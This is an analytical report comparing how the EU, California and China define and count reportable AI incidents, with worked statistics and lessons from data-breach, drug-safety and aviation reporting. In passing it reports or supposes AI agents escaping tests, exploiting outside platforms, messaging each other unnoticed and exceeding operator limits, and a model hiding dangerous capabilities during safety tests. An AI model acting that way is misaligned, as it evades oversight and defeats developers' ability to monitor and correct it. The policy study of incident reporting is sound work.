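The table adds two events for comparison: the AI dispatch agent that closed emergency calls and left a patient to die, and the chatbot company that exposed 1.2 million users' records. It assumes that all the EU's duties are in force, that the developers have signed the Code and, for the Chinese column, that each event affected a network in China. The answers in that column are all inferred from the text of the rules, because no Chinese authority has published a ruling on any of these cases.

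| Event | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | China, 2025 measures (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Unclear: exemption for testing before release, against "serious cybersecurity breach" | Not reportable, according to Cal OES: no "materially increased catastrophic risk" or injury | Unclear: direct loss of 5 million yuan, or the final clause |
| German wiki | Unclear, probably not: none of the listed harms | Not reportable: same conditions | Not reportable: no harmful content with 10,000 views |
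| Visa forms | Not reportable: none of the listed harms | Not reportable: no deception of the developer | Not reportable: no threshold reached |
| Medicare portal | Unclear: exemption for testing, and how bad a "serious" breach must be | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Unclear: relatively serious threat to the public interest |
| Death after a misread scan | Not reportable under the AI Act: medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights | Not reportable: no "loss of control", and fewer than 50 casualties | Not reportable: no criterion for deaths |
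| Stolen weights, no injury | Reportable: "exfiltration" of weights | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Unclear: "important data", or direct loss of 5 million yuan |
| Biased credit scoring | Reportable: breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Not reportable: no category for rights | Not reportable: no harm to a network or its data |
| Failed ambulance dispatch | Reportable: death of a person | Reportable: "loss of control" causing death | Reportable: essential services disrupted for 100,000 people |
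| Leak of 1.2 million chatbot users' records | Not reportable under the AI Act: a database error, for which data protection law has its own reports | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Reportable: personal information of 1 million people |

Only the ambulance failure is reportable everywhere, though for a different reason in each place. The EU requires a report because a patient died. California also requires the agent to have escaped its developer's control, and China requires the failure to have disrupted medical care for enough people. If the agent had closed a single call in error and the caller had died, the death would still be reportable in the EU, but the error might not count as a loss of control in California, and the disruption would fall far below China's threshold.

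Three events are clearly reportable under only one set of rules. The EU requires reports of the biased credit scores. It also requires companies that signed the Code to report the stolen weights, although China's measures might cover that theft too. Only China's measures cover the data leak. None of the nine events is reportable only in California. An event of that kind would have to be a deception that harmed nobody but revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, such as a model hiding during its developer's safety tests that it could design a biological weapon.

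Neither the visa forms nor the misread scan is reportable under any of these rules. The visa forms had almost no consequences. The misread scan killed a patient, but the laws leave such deaths to other reporting systems. Both rows total zero, so a zero could represent either a harmless mistake or a death that a government has recorded elsewhere.

All four real incidents could be control incidents under the voluntary definition that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, because in each one an agent took actions that nobody had instructed and that probably went beyond its operator's limits. The binding rules depend mostly on what an event damaged and how badly, while the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 were failures of control that did limited damage. This is why California's column has no "unclear" answers for the four incidents but also no reports.

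The nine events are not a random sample, so the number of reportable ones in each column does not show which law would receive more reports in a normal year. The counts also depend heavily on interpretation. The EU would count three of the four real incidents if the Commission resolved every doubt in favour of reporting, and none if it resolved every doubt against. China would count up to two if the incidents had happened on its networks. California would count none on Cal OES's reading.

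## What a national count of incidents measures

Because so much depends on how officials interpret the rules, a published total reflects more than how often AI systems cause harm. An event adds to a national count only if the law covers the system and the company involved, the event is severe enough, someone notices it, and the company reports it. Leaving aside mistaken reports, the expected count is a product:

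*expected count = events × share covered × share above the threshold × share detected × share reported*

Each share is a proportion of the events that remain after the previous step. For example, the share detected is the proportion of covered and sufficiently severe events that someone notices.

### Two countries with the same 1,000 events

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events in one year in each of two countries, one with a broad reporting law and the other with a narrow one.

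| Step | Broad law | Narrow law |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Covered by the law | 60%, leaving 600 | 10%, leaving 100 |
| Above the severity threshold | 10%, leaving 60 | 2%, leaving 2 |
| Detected | 50%, leaving 30 | 50%, leaving 1 |
| Reported | 80%, leaving 24 | 80%, leaving 0.8 |

The broad law should produce 24 reports a year and the narrow law 0.8, a thirtyfold difference. The whole difference comes from the definitions, since coverage differs by a factor of six and the threshold by a factor of five. Even if ten times as many events occurred in the country with the narrow law, its expected count would be only 8, and it would look three times as safe as the other country.

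The figure of 0.8 reports is an average over many years. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when many events each have a small, independent chance of leading to a report. If the expected count is λ, the probability of no reports is e^(−λ), which is about 45% for λ = 0.8. The country would receive one report in 36% of years, two in 14%, and more than two in 5%. The country with the broad law would receive between 15 and 34 reports in about 95% of years. So in almost half of years, readers would see a count of about 24 next to a count of zero, although as much had happened in both countries.

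Harmful AI events are probably not independent, because one faulty update can harm many customers on the same day. If they cluster, the country with the narrow law would have even more years without a report, and a few years with several reports.

### What changes each share

Coverage can change even if nobody amends the law. SB 53 covers more companies as more of them train models above its computing threshold, and it would cover fewer if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. Samwald and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice allows exempting small and medium-sized companies from some reporting commitments, so coverage there also depends on the size of the companies that build the models.

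The share of events that meet a reporting threshold depends on the kinds of harm that occur as well as on the law's wording. If chatbots gave safer medical advice while agents broke into more computer systems, a smaller share of events would injure anyone. A count limited to events that cause injury could then fall in a year when the total number of events rose.

Changing the threshold also affects detection, because people notice mild harm less often than severe harm. If the country with the broad law lowered its threshold so that 20% of covered events qualified instead of 10%, it would add 60 milder events. If companies noticed 20% of these and reported 80% of those they noticed, the expected count would rise from 24 to about 34. A researcher who doubled the old count to adjust for the lower threshold would get 48, which is too high.

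Detection depends on logs, complaints and outsiders who look for problems. OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agents were exchanging messages, and according to Euractiv, independent researchers, not the company, revealed the RubyGems episode. Uuk says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the number of detected incidents could fall even as the danger grows.

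Counts also depend on whose observations reach the authority. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency room in which staff most often identified new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers helped identify others. An authority that hears only from AI developers would miss incidents that only users had noticed.

A mature reporting system can capture a high share of incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation regulator. An airline has little reason to dispute that a bird hit an engine, but an AI company can often argue that an incident was not serious or that its model did not cause it. AI reporting is therefore unlikely to come close to 91% soon.

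Outsiders also struggle to tell an unreported incident from one below the threshold. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not the RubyGems episode. If both were serious incidents, the company reported half of them, but if only the first was, it reported all of them. OpenAI itself judges whether each one meets the threshold. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises raises a similar concern that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

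### What counts as one incident

Even with complete reporting, officials can count the same events in different units. Suppose a firm sells dispatch software to ambulance services in four EU countries, and the software runs on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk. A faulty update to the model delays ambulances for a week, and 12 people suffer serious harm: five in Germany, four in France, two in Italy and one in Malta.

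| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Faulty updates | 1 |
| Reports from the model's provider, if it combines similar incidents | 1 |
| Countries where people suffered harm | 4 |
| People harmed | 12 |
| Reports from both companies, if each files one per person | 24 |

All of these counts are valid. The choice of unit also changes how the countries compare. All four have a count of one if each counts the faulty update once, but Germany's count is five times Malta's if each counts people.

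The Code lets providers combine similar incidents but does not require it, so if two companies had identical failures, one could file a single report and the other 12, and both would comply. Providers also send their reports under the Code to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, so adding the two sets of figures would count any report sent to both twice.

The rules also treat location differently. Article 73 reports go to the country where the incident occurred, while SB 53 applies wherever the harm occurs. If a Californian company lost control of a model and someone in Lyon died as a result, both France and California might count the death. If countries counted incidents by the developer's location, a country without frontier developers might record none, even if foreign models injured many of its residents.

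Duplicate reports are still useful to investigators. Wei and Heim note that in the American database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the total and added information to another 7% that duplicated other sources. Whoever counts the incidents must first match the duplicates, which requires dates, locations and descriptions.

### Why a rate needs a denominator

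A country with more AI use has more opportunities for AI incidents, so comparing risk between countries requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or the hours they spend with AI systems. The choice of measure can change which country appears riskier.

| | Larger country | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 24 | 6 |
| Users | 60 million | 5 million |
| Hours of use | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
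| Reports per million users | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Reports per billion hours | 8 | 4 |

The larger country has four times as many reports, but the smaller one has three times as many per user. The larger country has more reports per hour of use, because the average user in the smaller country spends much more time on AI systems.

The right denominator for an incident rate depends on the harm. For a hiring tool, it could be the number of applicants scored. For agents, it could be the number of tasks attempted, since an agent can work for hours without a user present. For theft of model weights, the number of models or developers would be more useful than the number of users, which is almost irrelevant.

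The denominator also has to match what the law covers. If Article 73 covers a country's credit-scoring systems but not its general chatbots, dividing the country's Article 73 reports by its number of chatbot users produces a rate with no clear meaning.

Companies have much of this information, but the reporting rules do not require them to report it. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires developers to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not how many people use it. The nine items in a report under the EU's Code do not include total use either. A researcher could estimate total use from surveys, but not how many tasks agents carry out inside companies.

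### What authorities will publish

California has the clearest plan for publication. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The law does not explicitly require a total or a breakdown by type of incident.

Because such a report would cover "reviewed" incidents, one from December 2026 that Cal OES reviews in February 2027 would count in the later period. Cal OES can choose whether to review the public's reports, so a total that included them would depend partly on how much time its staff had.

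Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies. If the report mentioned one theft of model weights and the press already knew of a theft at one laboratory, readers could guess the company. Cal OES must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so it might merge categories. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders could not use that law to obtain them and check the summary.

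The Attorney General will publish a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports. An incident reported to the state by both a company and its employee could appear in both summaries.

The first Cal OES report may contain few incidents or none, since the agency decided that even the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. But *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an 18 November announcement from the Governor of California, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. California's government could therefore report dozens of AI incidents for 2026 or almost none.

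Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects confidential information in companies' reports. The Commission could normally still publish a total that revealed nothing about any one company, but the Act does not appear to require it to. The AI Office evidently compiles some information, because on 16 November it presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body that represents companies and civil society. Uuk's account of the meeting includes no figures.

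China's 2025 measures cover reports to the authorities and do not appear to require public totals. CNCERT, the national emergency response team for computer networks, has in some years published the number of cybersecurity incidents it handled, which was about 100,000 in 2020. Those figures come from a different system and cover problems such as malware and fake websites. A total under the 2025 measures would not be a count of AI incidents either, because the reports do not have to mention AI.

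No official count of incidents under any of these rules appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Commission was still collecting basic facts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was assessing the two companies' answers to questions that included whether their agents had hit organisations in the EU.

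### The argument that comparison is meaningless

The claim that differing definitions make comparison between countries meaningless has three premises:

1. To compare two counts, one needs the same quantity on both sides.
2. The national rules define different quantities.
3. No correction can recover a common quantity from the counts.

If all three premises are true, a reader can't tell from two national totals which country had more AI incidents. The worked example supports this, since the same number of events produced 24 reports in one country and usually none or one in the other. But each premise has exceptions, and these determine which comparisons are possible.

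### Comparing trends instead of totals

Researchers could compare how fast incidents grow in two countries without a common definition, as long as the four shares stay constant within each country. The shares then cancel out when researchers divide this year's count by last year's. A rise from 24 reports to 36 would suggest that events rose by half, whether the law covers 60% of them or 10%.

This is a good objection to the first premise, but it depends on the shares staying constant, which is unlikely in the next few years. The EU's duties for high-risk systems will cover more products as new ones replace exempt ones. California's officials recommended in November 2026 that the state expand incident reporting. If the legislature agrees, the state's count could rise sharply in the first year of the new rules even if models behave the same. Singer and colleagues warn that early choices in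 implementing SB 53, including how officials triage incident information, will shape California's approach for years. A later change to the triage could also disrupt the trend in the count.

Small counts make trends hard to see. If events doubled from 1,000 one year to 2,000 the next, the expected count under the broad law would rise from 24 to 48, and the actual count would almost certainly increase. Under the narrow law, the expected count would rise from 0.8 to 1.6, and the actual count would have only a 56% chance of increasing.

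Even reliable trends may concern different harms. If reports in the EU grew by 50% because of biased credit scores while California's grew by 10% because of lost control over models, the comparison would show only that the two authorities' categories had grown at different rates, not that AI was becoming dangerous faster in Europe.

### Comparing the events that every rule covers

The second premise, that definitions differ, is false for some pairs of countries. France and Germany will both use the legal definition of a serious incident in Article 73. Their authorities may still disagree about when a breach of rights is on a "large scale", and one may look harder for incidents than the other. These are reasons to compare their counts cautiously, but the argument from differing definitions does not apply to them. Nor will it apply to California, New York and Illinois from January 2027.

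The premise is much stronger for the EU, California and China, but their rules overlap in cases like the failed ambulance dispatch. In principle, researchers could compare only such cases. They would also have less reason to worry about undetected incidents, because a death and a large disruption are hard to overlook.

Few events meet both definitions. Of the nine events compared earlier, only the ambulance failure did, and it was hypothetical. If the EU reported 200 serious incidents and China 5,000 cybersecurity incidents, nobody outside the authorities could tell from those totals how many met the other side's definition. The overlap therefore allows a comparison only if the authorities publish detailed categories or individual cases.

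### Recoding individual reports

The best objection to the third premise is that a researcher with access to the reports could reclassify each incident under one definition. This works for the example of 1,000 events if every event that qualifies under the narrow law also qualifies under the broad one. The researcher would discard those of the 24 reports that the narrow law does not cover, leaving an expected 0.8, the same as in the other country. The comparison would then correctly suggest that the two countries had similar numbers of events.

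But the researcher would have discarded 29 of every 30 reports from the country with the broad law, and the remaining counts would be too small to learn much from. Over ten years, the expected count would be eight reports in each country. If one country really had twice as many events, the expected counts would be 16 and 8, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce.

Recoding can remove incidents from the broader count, but it can't add incidents that the narrower law never required companies to report. A common definition can therefore include only incidents that must be reported under both laws, so any comparison between the EU and California would leave out events such as biased hiring.

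The reports also have to contain enough detail. Those filed under the EU's Code are fairly likely to, since its nine items cover both the harm and its causes. Providers must keep their documentation for at least five years, so officials could return to a case if a definition changed. California's much shorter reports might be enough to identify a death but not to decide whether the damage would count as serious under EU law. In both places, confidentiality would limit the work to officials and people they trust.

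Another possible correction is to estimate the four shares and work back from reports to events. If the shares in the country with the broad law are 60%, 10%, 50% and 80%, its 24 reports imply 1,000 events. If detection could be anywhere between 25% and 75%, rather than exactly 50%, the same reports imply between about 670 and 2,000 events. Uncertainty about this one share produces a threefold range, though better evidence would narrow it.

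The same calculation shows that a count of zero carries some information. With the narrow law's shares, a country that had more than about 3,700 events would report zero in fewer than 5% of years. A single zero is therefore evidence against 10,000 events, but it doesn't show whether there were 100 or 1,000. Ranking countries by raw totals is meaningless, however, if nobody knows the shares even roughly, as is now the case for AI.

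### When a higher count is good news

A country can receive more reports because its companies and officials get better at finding incidents. Suppose the country with the broad law has 10% fewer incidents than the year before, but better monitoring raises the share detected from 50% to 75%. The expected count rises from 24 to 32.4, a 35% increase, even though fewer incidents occurred.

How to judge such an increase depends on the purpose of the reporting system. The European Commission lists an early warning system for the authorities and clear accountability for providers among the aims of Article 73. More reports are a sign that early warning is working, but from the standpoint of accountability they look like more failures. Readers need evidence beyond the total to tell which has happened, such as the severity of the incidents or the time companies took to find them.

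If voters, investors or other governments judged a country by how low its count was, its officials could easily lower it by interpreting the threshold narrowly, employing fewer inspectors or accepting a company's first explanation. In the example, halving detection reduces the expected count from 24 to 12. Halving the number of events would have the same effect on the count and on the country's ranking, but it is much harder because it requires safer AI systems.

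Companies face a similar choice. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company 5 million euros in investigations and lost business. If it stays silent and someone reveals the incident, it pays the 5 million plus a fine. With a fine of 15 million, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. With a fine of 1 million, close to the maximum under SB 53, that threshold rises to 83%. The EU can fine the largest companies far more than 15 million, which makes silence less attractive there. The calculation ignores conscience and reputation, but it shows why the share of incidents reported could differ between two places with identical definitions.

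Some officials benefit from high counts. The Californian announcement cited the dozens of escapes to support proposals that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. An agency that wants a larger budget could also count every report separately and leave mistaken ones in the total. Such overcounting might offset some underreporting, but nobody can assume the two errors are the same size.

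Companies received mixed signals about openness in 2026. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The possible offence is failing to assess risks during internal research, not the disclosure itself. But a competitor that concealed a similar failure would not be facing a possible investigation.

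## Cross-country counts of data breaches, medical, aviation and AI incidents

Governments have not yet published official AI incident counts that can be compared across countries, but they have counted incidents in data protection, drug safety and aviation for years. In these fields, many countries share the same definitions. If shared definitions were enough to make counts comparable, similar countries should report similar numbers of incidents.

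### Data breaches under one European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. An organisation must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. These rules have applied across the EU since May 2018. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply them too, and the UK kept almost the same text after leaving the EU.

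DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) gives notification rates in these 31 countries for the year to 27 January 2026. The table shows nine of them.

| Country | Notifications per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 223.79 |
| Denmark | 167.12 |
| Ireland | 112.86 |
| Germany | 40.97 |
| France | 13.65 |
| Belgium | 10.17 |
| Spain | 6.42 |
| Italy | 4.04 |
| Romania | 1.37 |

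The Dutch rate is 163 times the Romanian rate and 22 times that of neighbouring Belgium, which has similar wealth and internet use. Several authorities, including those of the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and Italy, had not yet published full figures, so DLA Piper extrapolated from average daily rates. But even if the true Dutch rate were half this estimate, it would still be about 80 times the Romanian rate.

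Average daily data breach notifications across all the countries rose by 22% in a year, from 363 to 443. DLA Piper says the cause is unclear, but mentions cyberattacks, press attention and new laws with their own reporting duties as possible reasons. It doesn't suggest reasons for the gap between countries.

The 22-fold gap between the Netherlands and Belgium is more likely to reflect reporting habits than differences in security. Dutch organisations have had a national duty to report data breaches since January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, and they report many small mistakes. In the Dutch authority's figures for 2019, most notifications concerned personal data sent to the wrong recipient. After posting a patient's test results to a neighbour who returned the letter, one clinic might notify the authority the same day, while another might decide that the mistake put nobody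 at risk. Both could defend their decision, because the law leaves the first judgement of risk to the organisation.

Ireland's high rate is probably also due to where companies report breaches. A company that operates in several EU countries usually notifies the authority where it has its main establishment, and many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. Ireland has less than a tenth of Italy's population, but its authority received more than twice as many notifications. Some of those notifications presumably concerned breaches of Italians' data.

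The ranking is fairly stable, with the Netherlands first and Romania last in both years, so chance can't explain the gap. However, Bulgaria rose seven places in one year. DLA Piper warns that some authorities changed how they record notifications, which significantly affected their rank.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notification only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. If this became law, notifications would probably fall most in countries that report many minor breaches. The gap in notifications between the Netherlands and Romania could then narrow even if neither country's data became safer.

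### Adverse drug reactions

Drug regulators and companies from the EU, Japan and the United States agreed in 1994 on common criteria for a serious adverse drug reaction. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens the patient's life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or leads to a birth defect. Doctors may also treat other medically important events as serious. Companies usually have 15 days to report serious cases to the regulator, although the American limit applies only to reactions that are also unexpected. Some countries require doctors to report reactions, but doctors in the UK and the United States generally do so voluntarily.

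Reporting rates for adverse drug reactions vary even more than those for data breaches. *Global Patterns of Adverse Drug Reactions Over a Decade* (Aagaard et al., 2012) analysed reports that countries had sent to the World Health Organization's database between 2000 and 2009. Annual rates ranged from 3 to 613 reports per million people in high-income countries, and from 0 to 21 in low-income countries. These figures include non-serious reactions, so the shared criteria applied to only some of the reports. But a 200-fold difference between wealthy countries is far too large to come from differences in how patients respond to medicines.

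Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with an estimate of how many reactions occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. Reporting rates in that middle half therefore ranged from 2% to 18%. If two countries' rates differed by that much, one would have nine times as many reports as the other for the same number of reactions.

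The review also provides some evidence that people report severe events more consistently, though apparently only in general practice. In five studies in that setting, doctors failed to report a median of 95% of all reactions but 80% of the more serious ones, so serious reactions were about four times as likely to be reported as reactions overall. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

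One reason is that a doctor must suspect the drug before reporting it. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was sold for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The heart attacks were severe and visible, but heart attacks are common, so a doctor treating one patient had little reason to blame a painkiller.

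Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed many incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They attributed this partly to the lack of a common framework. The drug reports suggest that a framework would solve only part of the problem, because reporting rates differ widely even where regulators use the same criteria for seriousness.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, considered what AI regulators could learn from reporting systems in health and transport. They warn that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage people from reporting, or overwhelm the authority with inconsistent, low-quality reports. They would therefore start by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave milder harms to voluntary reporting. This is sensible, but the rofecoxib case shows that a narrow definition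 of a severe event doesn't help if nobody recognises what caused the event.

### Aviation accidents and near misses

Aviation has the most precise shared definitions of the three fields. They come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains. Annex 13 defines an accident as an event, between the first person boarding a flight and the last person leaving, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. A death counts as a fatal injury only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. A broken arm is a serious injury, but a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose is not.

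A *serious incident* is an event with a high probability of an accident, such as a near-collision between two aircraft. It differs from an accident only in its result. The country where either occurs must quickly notify the other countries involved, such as those of the airline and the manufacturer. EU law gives pilots, controllers and engineers 72 hours to report a wider range of safety events to their organisation or the authority.

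Counts of fatal accidents are very consistent, even between organisations that define an accident differently. ICAO and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, each publish a worldwide annual count for commercial flights.

| Commercial flights in 2023 | ICAO | IATA |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 66 | 30 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 72 | 72 |

The one fatal accident in both counts was the crash of a Yeti Airlines plane in Nepal. The accident totals differ mainly because IATA counts an accident only if the aircraft suffers substantial damage. If turbulence breaks a flight attendant's leg but does not substantially damage the aircraft, ICAO counts an accident and IATA does not. Agreement on a single crash is weak evidence by itself, but the two organisations' death counts for 2022 were also close, at 160 for ICAO and 158 for IATA.

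Serious incidents are harder to count consistently because someone has to judge what nearly happened. If two aircraft pass 300 metres apart, one official may think a collision was highly probable and another may see only a minor lapse. American rules avoid some of this uncertainty by listing events that operators must report immediately, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. But a country that uses a list and one that relies on judgement can have different totals for the same flights.

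The number of minor events reported depends even more on how the law treats the people who report them. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes. In 2001, a new law made reporting mandatory and confidential and protected controllers from penalties. They filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

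People sometimes report minor events too. American authorities hear of most wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, though many do no damage, and pilots can report them without admitting a mistake. Wei and Heim add that the reports come from one main system and at least ten others, so if a pilot doesn't report a collision, an airport or air traffic controller still may. Whether people report an event therefore depends on its severity, but also on how easily they can identify its cause, how many of them notice it, and what they risk by reporting it.

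### The public collections of AI incidents

Without official counts of AI incidents, researchers mostly use public collections based on press reports. The two most prominent are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares their recent counts. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines entries from both with those from the AIAAIC Repository.

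| Collection | What it includes | Who selects the entries | Recent count | Entries in the combined dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm | Human editors, from submitted reports | 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | 1,200 |
| OECD monitor | AI incidents and hazards in the news | Language models, from an automated news feed | 435 incidents in January 2026; six-month average of 326 a month | 7,027 |
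| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Human editors | No recent annual total | 1,478 |

By 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,660 incidents and hazards. It records almost as many incidents in an average month as the AI Incident Database records in a year. OECD entries make up 72% of the three collections combined, so a study that simply pooled them all would mostly describe the OECD's data.

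Automation explains much of this difference. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with a news service, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events each day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and merges any duplicates. The number of incidents and hazards added each day is uncertain, because the same page gives it as around ten in one place and an average of 30 further down.

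Of the monitor's eight entries dated 5 December 2026, five were hazards. One was a warning about AI from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, and another included Samsung's plan to present a humanoid robot. On 4 December, the monitor recorded Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 as two separate hazards. It also listed a scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had prevented any loss. Under the OECD's own definitions, the scam would be a near miss and therefore a hazard.

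The entries also differ greatly in scale. One student's cheating in an exam in South Korea and a year of AI-assisted fraud in Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais, each count as one incident. A country could therefore have ten times as many entries as Brazil but far less harm.

The AI Incident Database has the same problem, although people edit it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched it for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They also had a language model estimate how many harmful conversations those entries covered, and the estimate rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries described general patterns instead of individual cases, including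 one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Counting entries therefore misses nearly all of the estimated increase, but the estimate depends mostly on how the language model interpreted a few general statements.

### How the press shapes the map

These collections will probably miss incidents that no newspaper covers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database's reports are almost exclusively in English and that the press tends to cover surprising or controversial events. It also cautions that such data usually reflects how people report more than how often incidents occur. The OECD's monitor collects news in many languages, so its counts by country should be less distorted, but they still depend on how many reporters a country has and what they consider news.

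A country's incident count depends partly on where the database's editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. Most concern fake videos or images of politicians. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of such material around an election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Kosovo has about 1.6 million people, so at the same rate per head the United States would have had about 3,200 new entries. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country.

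The same list includes events from years earlier, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021 and an earthquake in 2023. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) began August 2025 with entry 1153, and July 2026 ended with entry 1618, so the editors added 466 entries in those 12 months. Some of those entries cover incidents that happened long before, so the total can't be compared directly with the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI gives for 2025.

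Searching the local press makes the record more complete. In another roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that many scams imitate locally trusted people or institutions, which makes coverage in other languages particularly important. But a partial search improves the count for one country at a time, so the cluster would have appeared in Albania if Atherton had chosen it instead.

Press attention also favours well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. ChatGPT has a huge number of users, so this does not show that OpenAI's products are more dangerous per use. Journalists may also name ChatGPT in a headline but describe a less famous product only as "an AI tool".

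Harms that develop slowly are probably the least visible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children in the three collections, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone can report. A deepfake at a school does, because it has a victim, a date and often a police investigation. People may also disagree about whether a public event belongs in the count. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three of the recorded incidents it discussed might not qualify under some definitions, and warned that reviewers' views about countries or political groups could bias which incidents they include.

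The number of incidents in the OECD's monitor has risen sharply, but according to the monitor's website, they have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore compares the shares of coverage that different themes receive. This partly corrects for the growing interest in AI, though it still measures what journalists write about. Atherton, the database's editor, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide "is a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed.

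### Which AI incidents resemble plane crashes

Counts of fatal plane crashes are easy to compare between countries because the crashes are severe, almost impossible to hide and clearly involve aircraft. A few AI incidents share these features. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, there is a body, a vehicle and usually a police report, so authorities in both Phoenix and Shenzhen would probably record the death. Counts of such deaths could be fairly comparable even if the United States and China defined an AI incident differently.

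Many other deaths involving AI would resemble the heart attacks of patients on rofecoxib, because people would know of the death before they knew what contributed to it. One of the database's 2026 entries concerns Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria and failed to send urgent warnings to millions. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people, but the database took three years to add the system's part in it. Similarly, relatives may know that someone died by suicide long before they find the person's conversations with a chatbot. A rule that covers only deaths would avoid disputes about minor harm, but countries could still find different proportions of the deaths involving AI.

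AI laws also lack some of the details that make aviation counts consistent. The EU's definition of a serious incident has no equivalent of aviation's 30-day limit for deaths, so a patient's death a year after a misdiagnosis could still count if the law covered the AI system. Unlike an aircraft crash, a single model failure can also harm people in many countries at once. If companies reported such failures only where they had their headquarters, AI counts would be distorted in the same way as Ireland's data breach counts.

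Aviation authorities have better evidence, too. Investigators can recover a flight recorder and examine the wreckage, and airlines know how many flights they operated. For an AI incident, the company usually holds the logs, and outsiders seldom know how many people used the system. Gailmard and colleagues add that other firms may adapt a general-purpose model and introduce risks that its developer did not foresee. Investigators may then have to identify the version of the model involved before they can attribute the incident to a firm.

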